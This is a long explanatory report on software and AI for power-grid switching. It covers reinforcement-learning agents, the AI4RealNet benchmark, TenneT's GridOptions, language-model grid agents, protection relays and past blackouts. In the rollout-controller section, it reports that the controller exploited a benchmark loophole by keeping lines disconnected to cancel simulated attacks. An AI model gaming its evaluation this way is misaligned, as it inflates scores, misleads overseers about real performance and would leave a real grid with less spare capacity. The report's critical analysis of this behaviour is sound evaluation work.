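Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, try to solve this in two ways. Their agent acts only when the most heavily loaded line passes a threshold, so it isn't learning from thousands of quiet hours. A second neural network predicts the highest line loading $\hat\rho(a)$ that each action $a$ would lead to. The software keeps the few hundred actions with the lowest predictions and adjusts the agent's own score $\ell(a)$ for each:

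$$\text{adjusted score}(a) = \ell(a) - k\,\hat\rho(a)$$

The agent chooses an action with probability proportional to $e$ raised to the action's adjusted score. If two actions have equal scores before adjustment, $k$ is 10, and the predicted loadings are 90 and 110 per cent of the limit, the adjusted scores differ by 2. The agent is then about 7.4 times as likely to choose the safer action.

### Grid2Op and the L2RPN competitions

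Most of this research uses Grid2Op, a simulator developed by the French transmission grid company RTE. RTE also created the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, in which agents have to keep a simulated grid running. A simulation usually covers several days in five-minute steps, according to *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025). A common measure of success is how many steps the agent completes before a blackout.

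The 2026 competition took its name from AI4RealNet, an EU-funded research project. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, describe its rules:

| Feature | AI4RealNet 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grid | 118 nodes, 186 lines and 62 generators, in three regions |
| Length of a scenario | One week |
| What the agent observes | Topology, line flows, generation, planned outages, and a forecast of demand and renewable output for the next hour |
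| What it can do | Move connections between busbars, open or close lines, adjust generators, limit wind and solar output, and use storage |
| Limits on switching | One substation and one line per region in each step, then a three-step wait before acting on the same equipment again |
| When a line trips | After more than three steps in a row above its limit, or at once above twice its limit |
| Surprise outages | A simulated attacker can disconnect any of 22 lines |

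A scenario ends early if the power flow has no solution or if the generators can't make the adjustments needed to balance supply and demand. The score for a scenario is

$$0.8\,C_{\text{op}} + 0.2\,C_{\text{lc}},$$

where both parts run from −100 to 100. The operating score $C_{\text{op}}$ falls as costs rise, and those costs include any blackout. It is −100 for an immediate failure and 0 for an agent that does nothing. The low-carbon score $C_{\text{lc}}$ depends on how much of the available renewable energy the grid uses. An agent with an operating score of 60 and a low-carbon score of 80 would get 64.

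The simulator leaves out a lot that matters in a control room. It calculates a steady state every five minutes, so it can't show whether generators fall out of step in the seconds after a breaker opens. The agent normally receives exact values rather than the imperfect output of a state estimator, and its switches always work. The simulation has no crews working on the lines, and the agent doesn't have to call a neighbouring grid company before acting. An agent can complete a simulated week while breaking the N-1 rule for much of it, as long as no line trips whose loss would make the grid fail.

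Dogoulis and Cordy's results show how much harder the task gets on a larger grid. They tested each method on five unseen weeks of 2,017 steps each:

| Grid | Possible actions | Standard reinforcement learning | Dogoulis and Cordy's method | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 209 | 1,679 steps | 2,017 steps | 2,017 steps (tries every action) |
| 36 substations | 66,978 | 1,391 steps | 1,774 steps | Higher reward (tries every action) |
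| 118 nodes | 73,357 | 113 steps | 435 steps | 718 steps (LJN) |

On the smallest grid, Dogoulis and Cordy's agent did as well as a program that simulated every possible action one step ahead. On the largest, which included simulated attacks, it kept the grid running for an average of 36 hours out of a week. LJN, an agent adapted from the winner of a 2023 competition, lasted about 60 hours using only switching, but it relies heavily on hand-built rules and lists of actions for that particular grid. Part of the gap is because Dogoulis and Cordy's agent could make only one change per step, although several were allowed.

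### The rollout method on the AI4RealNet benchmark

Krame Kadurha and colleagues got much further in November 2026 with a controller that relies on simulation instead of a learned policy. It had the advantage of adjusting generators and storage as well as the topology, so its result isn't directly comparable with the 435 steps above.

At each step, the controller collects possible actions from several sources, including a library of 907 busbar arrangements that relieved overloads in earlier simulations and an optimiser that proposes changes to generation and storage. The controller then runs rollouts, which simulate taking an action and doing nothing more for the rest of a ten-minute period. It compares the results by overload, wasted renewable energy and redispatch cost, and combines actions from different regions if this improves the outcome.

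The controller completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test, with a score of 64.39. It made 99 per cent of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds, well within a five-minute step. In a separate set of 764 scenarios, the controller completed 706, while a baseline that took no action completed 152.

Part of this success comes from a loophole in the benchmark, which cancels an attack on a region if a line the attacker could target there is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region whenever the grid isn't too heavily loaded. In the 764 scenarios, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62.

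When the researchers stopped the controller from opening those lines, it still completed 679 scenarios, so most of its success doesn't depend on the loophole. But the tactic would be a bad idea on a real grid, because disconnecting a line wouldn't prevent a lightning strike and would leave the grid with less spare capacity when one came. The controller also doesn't simulate this action before taking it.

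The researchers also tried adding machine learning. A model that suggested extra actions made no detectable difference, and a model that ranked the actions only matched the hand-written formula. Classifiers that predicted whether the grid would survive the next few hours ranked a safe action above an unsafe one only 57 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A policy that chose actions directly got worse with training. Stronger models might do better, but the evidence so far on this benchmark favours simulating each action over trusting a learned policy.

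Even so, the controller failed in 19 of the 208 weeks. Simulating every ordinary action before taking it doesn't prevent every failure, partly because the simulations cover only a short time ahead and don't include surprise outages. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often the controller would cause a blackout on a real grid.

### GridOptions at TenneT

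GridOptions, the advisory tool at the Dutch transmission grid company TenneT, solves a smaller problem and has more time to do it. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covers nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where new solar farms have changed the power flows. Control-room operators use the tool in the evening to plan the next day, so the calculation can take up to an hour.

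The software first calculates approximate power flows for every allowed topology at each time of the next day, both without an outage and after each possible outage. An allowed topology has at most three open bus couplers and at least two lines on each busbar of a split substation. The software then looks for topologies that stay within limits for as long as possible, because operators don't want to switch every hour.

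Next, it turns these topologies into plans for the whole day. Suppose there are two topologies, normal and split, and the software gives each a cost based on how heavily it loads the lines:

| | Morning | Midday | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Split | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Staying in the normal topology all day gives a total penalty of 12. If each switch between topologies adds 1, the best plan is to split the substation at midday and return to normal in the evening, for a total of 7. If each switch adds 3, that plan totals 11, and it is better to keep the substation split all day, which needs no switching between topologies and totals 8. GridOptions solves this kind of problem with a standard shortest-path algorithm and repeats it with many different weights. It then selects about 20 to 30 plans that differ in useful ways, checks them with the full power-flow software that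 TenneT already uses, and shows operators the loadings hour by hour.

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. A line at 115 per cent of its limit would drop to between 92 and 103.5 per cent, so some overloads would still need redispatch. They say the plans also compared well with the ones operators often consider, but give no figure.

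TenneT first deployed a simpler version of the full design, giving operators a fixed shortlist of plans that the software checks against each new forecast. Calculating new plans each day took too long, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans every evening. Engineers analyse past days to find better plans and discuss these with the operators before updating the list, perhaps once a month.

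*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool had eight users by 2025, all senior operators. The study measured how easily operators could use the tool, but not how often they followed its plans or how much redispatch it avoided, which would be the best evidence of its value.

### Language models that run grid studies

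A language model can take a request in plain English, such as "find a way to relieve this line", and decide which calculations to run. The simplest systems only advise, such as GAIA, a language model trained on text about power dispatch to answer operators' questions. GridMind calls established software to calculate power flows and check outages, then explains the results. Grid-Agent also proposes changes to switches and other equipment, tries them on a simulated copy of the grid, and undoes them if they break a limit.

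Rolling back a simulation is easy because the software restores an earlier copy. On a real grid, reclosing a breaker may not undo the damage if other lines have already tripped.

Developers have tested several of these systems on their own sets of tasks, which makes the scores hard to compare. Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, combined eight existing benchmarks into one set of 519 tasks. Half of each system's score depends on whether its records show that it ran the right study on the right version of the grid, so a lucky guess can't earn full marks:

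| System | What it can use | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Grid Studio | Specialised grid software | 99.9% |
| Power-Agent | Claude Code with added grid tools and instructions | 99.4% |
| Codex CLI | General programming tools | 99.4% |
| Claude Code | General programming tools | 85.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No tools | 40.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | No tools | 28.3% |

Huang and colleagues work for Grid Agents, the company that makes Grid Studio (a different system from Grid-Agent), so an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful. But the advantage of using tools is too large to be in much doubt. Of the 109 tasks on grids with more than 2,000 nodes, Grid Studio passed 108 and the models without tools passed none.

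These scores mostly measure whether an agent can run a study correctly. Only 7 of the 519 tasks involve choosing switching actions, all after two lines have failed. No model without tools solved more than two of the seven. Grid Studio solved them all, but seven tasks are too few to show that it would reliably find good actions on a real grid.

A separate test suggests that language models should leave the search to an optimiser. Huang and colleagues asked their agent to plan grid upgrades for new projects, with and without an optimiser. Both versions cleared every overload the projects caused, but the plans made with the optimiser were 33 to 67 per cent cheaper on average. An agent looking for a switching action may also benefit from calling a program such as Elia's.

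*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes work at RTE that connects language models to the company's own simulator. In preliminary tests, including some on full-size models of RTE's grid, an agent could load a network, set up an N-1 study, run it and retrieve the results. The software keeps track of the network between steps so that the agent doesn't accidentally return to an earlier version partway through a study. Picault and Goubet want people to approve critical actions, and they say several problems must be solved before RTE could use such agents in operations.

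### What grid companies use today

Topology software is already in use, but mostly for planning. NESO found 13 grid companies in Europe, Asia and the United States using partly developed tools. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations and advises the control room. One tool in North America has saved $100 million in congestion costs, the best evidence in NESO's review that these recommendations can be valuable in practice.

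The same review found no tool that could automatically and accurately handle line overloads, voltage and stability together on a large scale. Grid companies also had not fully connected the tools to SCADA and their other control-room systems. NESO estimates that full automation would take £50 million to £100 million of investment over several years.

Much of the newer work is at an earlier stage. Planners at two European grid companies are evaluating Elia's search tool. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* describes a German project that tests learned methods on models of real grids and aims to eventually build a control-room recommender. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain et al., 2024) introduced eGridGPT, a language-model system for control rooms developed at a US national laboratory.

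The US Department of Energy is funding more tools of this kind through its Genesis Mission. The programme covers AI for managing grid operations, supporting operators in real time, and speeding up the studies needed to connect new projects (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). The funding shows government interest, but it isn't evidence that any of the tools work in a control room.

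AI already acts without sign-off in at least one related task. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission grid company, uses software that decides how much balancing power the grid needs, selects the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. This changes how much generators and other suppliers provide, but not the grid's topology.

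## Which switching already happens without a person?

Protection relays have tripped breakers without sign-off since the early twentieth century, and grid companies have since added several other kinds of automatic switching. Nearly all of it follows fixed logic: engineers decide in advance which measurements will lead to which action. These are the main kinds:

| Equipment | Trigger | Action | Typical speed | If it errs |
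|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | Currents or voltages that indicate a fault | Trips the breakers around the fault | A fraction of a second | A healthy line trips, or the fault continues until backup relays disconnect a wider area |
| Automatic recloser | Fault current on a line | Opens, waits and recloses, often several times | Opens in a fraction of a second, recloses within seconds | It re-energises a fallen wire |
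| Under-frequency load shedding | Frequency below a set level | Disconnects blocks of customers | A few tenths of a second | Customers lose power needlessly, or the frequency keeps falling |
| Remedial action scheme | A defined outage or overload | Trips generators, load or lines | Often under a second | The grid loses generation or load needlessly, or an overload spreads |
| FLISR | A fault that reclosing didn't clear | Isolates one section and resupplies the rest | Under a minute | It overloads a neighbouring line or re-energises the fault |

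### Protection relays

The logic in a relay can be very simple. One common type protects a transformer by comparing the currents in its windings, adjusted for their different voltages. Counting current into the transformer as positive and current out as negative, the relay calculates

$$I_{\text{op}} = |I_1 + I_2|, \qquad I_{\text{res}} = |I_1| + |I_2|.$$

The relay trips if $I_{\text{op}}$ is above a minimum and the ratio $I_{\text{op}}/I_{\text{res}}$ is above a limit. Suppose the minimum is 0.2 times the rated current and the limit is 0.3. In a healthy transformer at full load, 1.0 flows in and 1.0 flows out, so $I_{\text{op}}$ is zero. If an internal fault diverts current so that only 0.4 flows out, $I_{\text{op}}$ is 0.6 and the ratio is 0.43, so the relay trips. The relay checks the ratio because a fault elsewhere can send a very large current through a healthy transformer, and a small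 percentage error in the sensors could then push $I_{\text{op}}$ above the minimum.

More sensitive relay settings catch smaller faults but cause more unnecessary trips. *2026 RF Protection Workshop Presentations* (2026), from ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in part of the United States, includes a case in which a relay was slow to detect a small fault in a transformer's tap changer, and the fault badly damaged the contacts and cables. Engineers later replayed the recording through a relay with a second, more sensitive method, which responded about 0.07 seconds sooner. The replay can't show how much damage this would have prevented.

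### How often protection fails

A misoperation occurs when protection equipment trips unnecessarily, trips too slowly or fails to trip. The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations as a percentage of all protection operations, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). NERC, which sets and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid, recorded 1,085 misoperations and 19,370 operations in 2024. The rate was 5.6 per cent, down from 6.4 per cent in 2020, based on figures from NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025).

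The misoperation rate of one in 18 leaves out all the times a relay correctly did nothing, which is why it seems high for equipment that acts without a person's approval. North America has about 36,000 high-voltage circuits and large transformers. Even if every misoperation had involved one of them, each would have averaged about one misoperation every 33 years.

The errors tend to come at bad times. Of the 60 transmission events in 2024 that met NERC's criteria for analysis, 34 involved a misoperation. This may be partly because a misoperation can turn a minor fault into an event large enough to report. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips are by far the most common kind, and notes that misoperations have historically made most cascading outages worse.

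More recent regional figures are similar. WECC, which oversees reliability in western North America, reported a rate of 4.3 per cent for the last quarter of 2025. In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Bernhagen reports a rate of nearly 6 per cent in the Midwest for 2024 and a similar projected rate for 2025.

Incorrect settings and relay failures are the most common causes of misoperations across North America. In ReliabilityFirst's region, settings errors have been increasing since 2023. Many misoperations therefore begin with a human mistake, perhaps years before the relay trips, and someone may well have approved the incorrect settings.

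### Reclosers and fast-trip settings

Reclosing is dangerous when a live wire has fallen, because each attempt sends current through the wire again and may injure someone or start a fire. Many grid companies in dry areas therefore turn off automatic reclosing during fire season.

PG&E uses fast-trip settings on power lines in and near areas of high fire risk. These settings, officially called Enhanced Powerline Safety Settings, make protection devices respond to smaller fault currents and disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second. Less energy then reaches whatever is touching the wire. PG&E doesn't let the line reclose automatically, so a crew usually has to check it before PG&E restores power.

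These settings cover 44,000 miles of line and 2 million customers. PG&E reports that in 2024, lines with the settings had 65 per cent fewer reportable fires in high fire-threat districts than the average for 2018 to 2020. Some of the reduction could come from weather, tree trimming or stronger equipment. PG&E's *2025 WMP Annual Implementation Report*, a filing on its wildfire plan, lists 57 reportable fires in those districts in 2025, the fewest on record, but that total reflects all of the company's fire-prevention work.

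Fast-trip settings cause more and larger outages. Normally, if a branch falls on a side line serving 30 homes, a fuse there blows and only those homes lose power. With fast-trip settings, a device on the main line may trip before the fuse blows, cutting off 1,000 homes until a crew has inspected the line. A long outage can be dangerous for someone who relies on electric medical equipment. In 2025, PG&E provided more than 2,100 portable batteries and 1,600 permanent ones to customers at risk of outages from these settings or from planned fire-safety shutoffs.

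Energy Safety (2024), California's regulator for utility wildfire safety, approved PG&E's plan but told the company to improve its evaluation of the settings' effects on safety. To show whether the settings are worthwhile, PG&E would need to report not only the fire figures but also how many outages the settings caused, how long the outages lasted and what harm they did.

### Shedding load to save the grid

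When generation falls short of demand, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Before any other response begins, the frequency changes at a rate of

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2H}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the shortfall as a share of the running generators' capacity, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy in their rotating parts could supply full output. On a 60-hertz grid with $H$ equal to 4, a 10 per cent shortfall lowers the frequency by 0.75 hertz per second. If the first relays disconnect customers at 59.5 hertz, they act after about two-thirds of a second. With half the inertia, which is possible on a grid with a lot of wind and solar power, they act after one-third.

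Nobody could choose which customers to disconnect quickly enough, so engineers decide in advance which blocks of customers the relays will disconnect at each frequency. If the relays disconnect too few, the frequency can keep falling until generators trip to prevent damage. The relays can also make the shortage worse if they disconnect a neighbourhood whose rooftop solar panels are producing more power than it uses.

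Brazil's grid automatically shed 31 per cent of its load on 15 August 2023, as a last defence against a collapse that other automatic equipment had started. A presentation published by ReliabilityFirst explains that faulty protection logic caused a misoperation on one 500-kilovolt line. About half a second later, another automatic scheme tripped four more lines, and the disturbance spread.

### Remedial action schemes

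A remedial action scheme can let a grid company use more of its lines' capacity without breaking the N-1 rule. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt power station exports through two lines, each with an emergency rating of 700 megawatts. If one line trips, the other has to carry everything, so the station can normally export only 700. With a scheme that disconnects a 300-megawatt generator as soon as either line trips, it can export all 1,000.

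This extra capacity is available every hour, but the grid now depends on the scheme. If the scheme fails when a line trips, the other line carries 1,000 megawatts and will probably trip too. If the scheme operates by mistake, the grid loses 300 megawatts of generation unnecessarily. Schemes can also interact badly with other equipment, as happened in the 2011 blackout in the south-western United States, so US rules require a review before a new scheme enters service.

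### FLISR on one line

Consider a distribution line with three sections, A, B and C, each serving 1,000 customers. Power enters A through a substation breaker. Switch 1 connects A to B, and switch 2 connects B to C. At the far end of C, an open switch called a tie separates the line from a neighbouring one. A tree falls on section B:

1. **Detect.** The breaker trips, recloses, trips again and stays open. All 3,000 customers lose power.
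2. **Locate.** Sensors at the breaker and switch 1 measured fault current, but the sensor at switch 2 didn't. The fault must be in B.
3. **Isolate.** The software opens switches 1 and 2, then closes the breaker to restore power to A.
4. **Check spare capacity.** Section C was drawing 2.5 megawatts before the fault. The neighbouring line carries 6 megawatts and has a limit of 9, so it can take C.
5. **Resupply.** The software closes the tie, and C has power again. Only the 1,000 customers in B have to wait for the repair.

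Step four can go wrong even if the measurements are correct. Suppose C's customers were actually using 3.5 megawatts, of which their own solar panels supplied 1. The panels shut down during the outage and usually wait several minutes before reconnecting. The neighbouring line would therefore have to carry 9.5 megawatts, above its limit.

If the repair takes two hours and nobody can restore power to A or C sooner, the fault causes 360,000 customer-minutes of interruption. If FLISR restores power to A and C after one minute, the total is 122,000. If a control-room operator has to approve the switching and power returns to A and C after six minutes, the total is 132,000. Waiting for approval adds little to the total, but it leaves 3,000 customers rather than 1,000 without power for more than five minutes. This affects outage statistics because the US industry counts only interruptions of at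 least five minutes as sustained outages.

The same pattern appears in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014), an evaluation of 266 FLISR operations between April 2013 and March 2014:

| Type of switching | Reduction in customers interrupted | Reduction in customer-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-initiated | 35% | 47% |
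| Fully automated | 55% | 53% |

Automation made a large difference to the number of customers interrupted but a much smaller one to the total minutes of interruption. The two groups came from different companies and networks, so automation may not account for all of the difference. The reductions are also relative to estimates of what would have happened without FLISR. The evaluation's headline saving of 38 million customer-minutes is about twice the saving in its detailed tables, which may not include every project.

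NSTAR, a Massachusetts grid company, first had its software propose switching sequences for a control-room operator to approve. After testing all 166 of its restoration loops this way, it made them automatic in 2013. CenterPoint, in Houston, still required operator approval at the time of the evaluation because it wanted more experience with the equipment. NSTAR also found that some switches had no radio coverage, a serious weakness in a system that has to work when the grid is damaged.

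More recent company results also point to shorter outages. T&D World's *Carroll EMC Reduces Outage Duration* reports a 38 per cent reduction at Carroll EMC, a cooperative in Georgia. Power Magazine's *Advanced Power Grid Sensors and Switches Reduce Downtime and Improve System Reliability* describes fewer and shorter outages at PPL Electric in Pennsylvania. These results are encouraging, but milder weather can also shorten outages.

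### How a learned model differs from fixed logic

Engineers can write down exactly what will make the transformer relay trip. They can also calculate how a neural network will respond to any particular set of measurements, but they usually can't list all the situations in which it would open a given breaker. In *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), an IEEE working group report, Hu, Mulawarman and colleagues argue that physics-based relays tend to fail predictably, which makes them easier to correct. Learned models often do badly on signals unlike those in their training data.

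Engineers study both kinds of system before use, but a learned model needs far more test cases, and real faults are scarce. Hu and colleagues note that China's State Grid had about 2,000 faults a year on 620,000 kilometres of high-voltage line, or one for every 310 kilometres. At that rate, a 100-kilometre line would have about ten faults in 30 years. Simulations can provide millions of examples, but they may not match the real grid.

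Fixed logic has this problem too. Before Brazil's blackout, engineers relied on the grid company's studies, whose models overstated how well wind and solar farms would support the voltage. The loss of one line then lowered the voltage much more than the engineers expected.

A high success rate in testing can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues warn that a learned scheme with a 99.9 per cent success rate could still cause dozens of errors a day across a large grid. For example, if 10,000 relays each assessed five disturbances a day, a 0.1 per cent error rate would produce 50 mistakes a day. NERC records about three misoperations a day across North America. NERC's 5.6 per cent misoperation rate isn't comparable with a 0.1 per cent test error rate, because the test may include many cases where the relay should do nothing.

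How much of the grid an error affects depends mainly on what the software controls. A transformer relay normally trips only the breakers around its transformer, and FLISR usually affects a few neighbouring lines. Remedial action schemes and load shedding can affect a whole region, so engineers have to study how they interact with other equipment. A program that can reconfigure any substation can also affect a whole region, and engineers have many more possible actions to study. A neural network with a narrow task inside one relay poses a much smaller risk.

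Relay logic and settings normally stay the same until an engineer changes them. A grid company can freeze a learned model too, but Hu and colleagues warn that it may need retraining when the grid's topology changes. Retraining could change its behaviour even in situations that engineers had already tested, so they would have to test it again.

Fixed logic can still become incorrect when the grid changes. In a power swing, power surges back and forth between groups of generators. Many relays distinguish a swing from a short circuit by how quickly the measured impedance changes, but swings are faster on a grid with less inertia. In Brazil, the impedance crossed the relays' timing zone in less than half a cycle (under a hundredth of a second), and several relays didn't respond as intended.

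### Machine learning in protection devices

Machine learning is used in grid protection mostly in narrow roles. Hu and colleagues describe a commercial relay that uses a neural network to help time reclosing. After a fault on one of a transmission line's three phases, the relay can open that phase alone and reclose it, usually within a second. While that phase is open, the two live phases can keep a weak arc burning at the fault. If the breaker recloses too soon, the fault returns and the relay trips the line again.

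The neural network uses the voltage on the open phase to detect whether the arc has gone out. The developers trained it mostly on simulations, along with many recordings of real arcs. The relay combines its output with the results of conventional methods, so a mistake by the network doesn't determine the relay's decision by itself. In one example, detecting the end of the arc could have cut the wait from 1.2 seconds to 0.5. Hu and colleagues show the network working on three recordings but give no error rate.

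AI can also help engineers choose relay settings. After a relay in Colombia failed to trip during a blackout, its owner corrected the line length in its records and used a program to find new settings. The program combined hand-written rules with an evolutionary search, rather than learning from past faults. On simulated faults, its settings scored 50 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for conventional ones. But a review found that the new settings could still trip the line for some faults beyond its far end, so the final settings included a 0.1-second delay.

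EPRI is studying an AI tool that reads substation diagrams and develops relay settings (Ndusorouwa, 2026, *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG*). A NERC working group on protection held a brainstorming session on AI in June 2026 and has set up a small team to write a short paper. Incorrect settings are a leading cause of misoperations, so a good tool could prevent many misoperations. But if engineers miss an error in the settings it develops, the relay will act on that error without human approval.

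## What damage have wrong or late switching decisions done?

Protection equipment misoperates every day but large blackouts are rare, so most wrong switching actions do limited damage. The worst ones can kill someone or black out a whole country. These are the main physical hazards:

- A switch re-energises a line while a crew is working on it.
- A recloser or a control-room operator sends power through a fallen wire, which starts a fire or electrocutes a passer-by.
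- Opening a line pushes its power onto neighbouring lines, which overload and trip in turn.
- Disconnecting equipment that holds the voltage down lets it rise until it damages insulation or makes generators trip.
- Closing a breaker between two parts of the grid that are out of step causes a surge of current that can damage generators.
- Customers lose power, which can be fatal for people who depend on electric medical equipment.

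The surge from an out-of-step connection depends on the phase angle, which measures how far one side's voltage cycle is ahead of the other's. If both sides have voltage $V$ and the angle between them is $\delta$, the voltage across the open breaker is

$$\Delta V = 2V\sin(\delta/2).$$

At 10 degrees the voltage difference is 17 per cent of $V$, and at 60 degrees it equals $V$. A large angle can also develop between the two ends of a line that has just tripped, so control-room operators can't always undo a trip by reclosing the line.

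Overloads, overvoltage and loss of supply can also result from acting too late. Four large blackouts show how much time people had:

| Blackout | Time in which staff could have acted | Length of the final collapse | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | About an hour after the first important line tripped | About 6 minutes | An area with 50 million people |
| Europe, 2006 | 31 minutes after a line was opened | 15 seconds | More than 15 million households |
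| US Southwest, 2011 | 44 minutes after an unseen warning | 11 minutes | 2.7 million customers |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Two hours after the voltage began to vary significantly | 24 seconds | All of mainland Spain and Portugal |

These were failures of people, procedures and conventional automation, but they are still useful for judging newer software because it would have had to work with the same data and deadlines.

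### North America, 14 August 2003

The problems that led to the 2003 blackout began around Cleveland and Akron, in the territory of the Ohio grid company FirstEnergy. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), a 597-megawatt generator there tripped at 13:31. FirstEnergy didn't run a contingency analysis afterwards.

FirstEnergy's alarm software froze at about 14:14. The main server failed at 14:41 and passed the frozen program to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. But the alarms were still frozen, and the IT staff didn't ask the control room whether they were working. The operators didn't know the alarms had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

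At 15:05 a 345-kilovolt line touched an overgrown tree and tripped while carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. The grid no longer met the N-1 rule. A second line hit a tree at 15:32 while carrying 88 per cent of its rating, and a third hit one at 15:41 while carrying 93 per cent. Each trip pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

MISO, the reliability coordinator, couldn't see the danger either. An analyst there had turned off the automatic trigger that ran the state estimator every five minutes, in order to fix a fault, then went to lunch without turning it back on. Someone noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator couldn't reach a solution because another Ohio line had tripped by then and the model still showed it in service. MISO's tools returned to normal at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

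Other companies had some of the missing information. A neighbouring grid company phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a line that had tripped and reclosed, but FirstEnergy's control room had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. At 15:35 the same neighbour asked for help relieving a possible overload, unaware that the second line had tripped three minutes earlier.

The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of load. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

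The Task Force concluded that the blackout was preventable, but which tools would have prevented it is a matter of interpretation. An overload forecast would not have predicted the first line trip, because the line was carrying less than half its rated load. A forecast of tree growth might have predicted it. FirstEnergy flew over its lines twice a year, but the Task Force found that these flights couldn't reliably show how close the trees were to the lines.

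Software that recommends switching actions would probably have worked poorly, since it needs a valid state estimate and MISO had none for most of the afternoon. Automatically cutting demand around Cleveland might have relieved the remaining lines, but it would have caused a smaller blackout. More careful human checks look like the best remedy, because if the IT staff had asked about the alarms at 15:08, the control room would have had almost an hour to find the tripped line and reduce the load on the others.

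### Europe, 4 November 2006

A shipyard in northern Germany asked the grid company E.ON Netz to switch off a two-circuit, 380-kilovolt line over the river Ems at 01:00 on 5 November 2006 so that a new ship could pass beneath it. E.ON Netz and two neighbouring grid companies, RWE and TenneT, studied the plan and found it secure, according to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's transmission grid companies. The three companies also agreed to reduce electricity trade across the Dutch border while the line was out.

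The shipyard then asked to bring the time forward by three hours. E.ON Netz agreed provisionally but did not tell its neighbours until 19:00 that evening, too late to reduce the trade. RWE checked its own grid at 21:30 and found it heavily loaded but secure. E.ON Netz's staff judged from experience that their grid would also meet the N-1 rule, and opened the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39 without running a calculation to check.

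They were wrong. The flow on another line, from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, rose by more than 600 megawatts, and UCTE's later simulations showed that it would have tripped immediately if either of two other lines had been lost.

The relays at the two ends of the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line also had different settings. E.ON Netz's relay would trip at 3,000 amps and RWE's at 2,100. RWE had sent its settings to E.ON Netz in 2003 and mentioned them again by phone that evening, but E.ON Netz's control-room operators didn't take them into account.

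At 22:08 RWE called to ask for urgent action. E.ON Netz decided to connect two busbars at Landesbergen, expecting this to reduce the current on the line by about 80 amps. Instead, the current rose by 67 amps, and the line tripped two seconds later. Fifteen seconds after that, the European grid had split into three parts.

The western part was suddenly short of about 8,900 megawatts, and its frequency fell to about 49 hertz in eight seconds. Many wind farms and small power stations then tripped, which made the shortage worse. Automatic load shedding disconnected about 17,000 megawatts of demand and prevented a much larger blackout.

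Seven attempts to reconnect the three parts failed before one worked. In several, the frequencies of the parts being joined differed by about 0.3 hertz, so the phase angle between them ran through a full circle every 3.3 seconds and stayed within 10 degrees of zero for less than 0.2 seconds at a time. Automatic devices timed the closing of the breakers, but the lines soon tripped again. One attempt also tripped two transformers and another line. The first successful connection was made when the difference was about 0.18 hertz, on a shorter line closer to power stations. The grid was fully reconnected 38 minutes after the split.

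UCTE reasonably doesn't count the busbar connection as a cause of the disturbance, because the grid was already insecure. But the connection shows that a switching action can do the opposite of what experienced staff expect. When the investigators simulated it using data from 22:00, they got the 67-amp increase, so a simulation beforehand would have revealed the mistake.

By this analysis, a proper calculation before opening the line would have helped more than a better forecast. Much of the extra flow around 22:00 came from routine hourly changes in power stations' output and trade. But the calculation would have needed the right limits. E.ON Netz's own rules allowed up to 2,550 amps on the line for an hour, so a program using that figure could have approved a flow that would trip RWE's relay.

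Faster automatic switching would have helped only if the software had simulated the action first, which the operators had enough time to do themselves. They could also have used redispatch, as they had in similar situations, but E.ON Netz saw no immediate need for it between 21:40 and 22:07, and after that it was too late. German rules also required them to try topology changes before redispatch.

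### US Southwest, 8 September 2011

The 2011 blackout began with routine work at a substation in Arizona, where a technician had to isolate a bank of capacitors on a 500-kilovolt line that carried power towards San Diego. According to the joint report by FERC and NERC (2012), a control-room operator read out the steps and the technician repeated each one. The technician completed step 6 but wrote the time beside step 8. After several conversations about getting help with a later task, he looked at the sheet and continued from step 9, skipping steps 7 and 8.

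Step 8 would have closed a switch to carry the current around the capacitors. Without that step, the switch he opened in step 9 was still carrying current, and an arc formed across the gap. He stayed beneath the arc and tried to put it out by opening the switch further. At 15:27:39 the arcs on two phases touched, and protection relays correctly tripped the line within 43 milliseconds.

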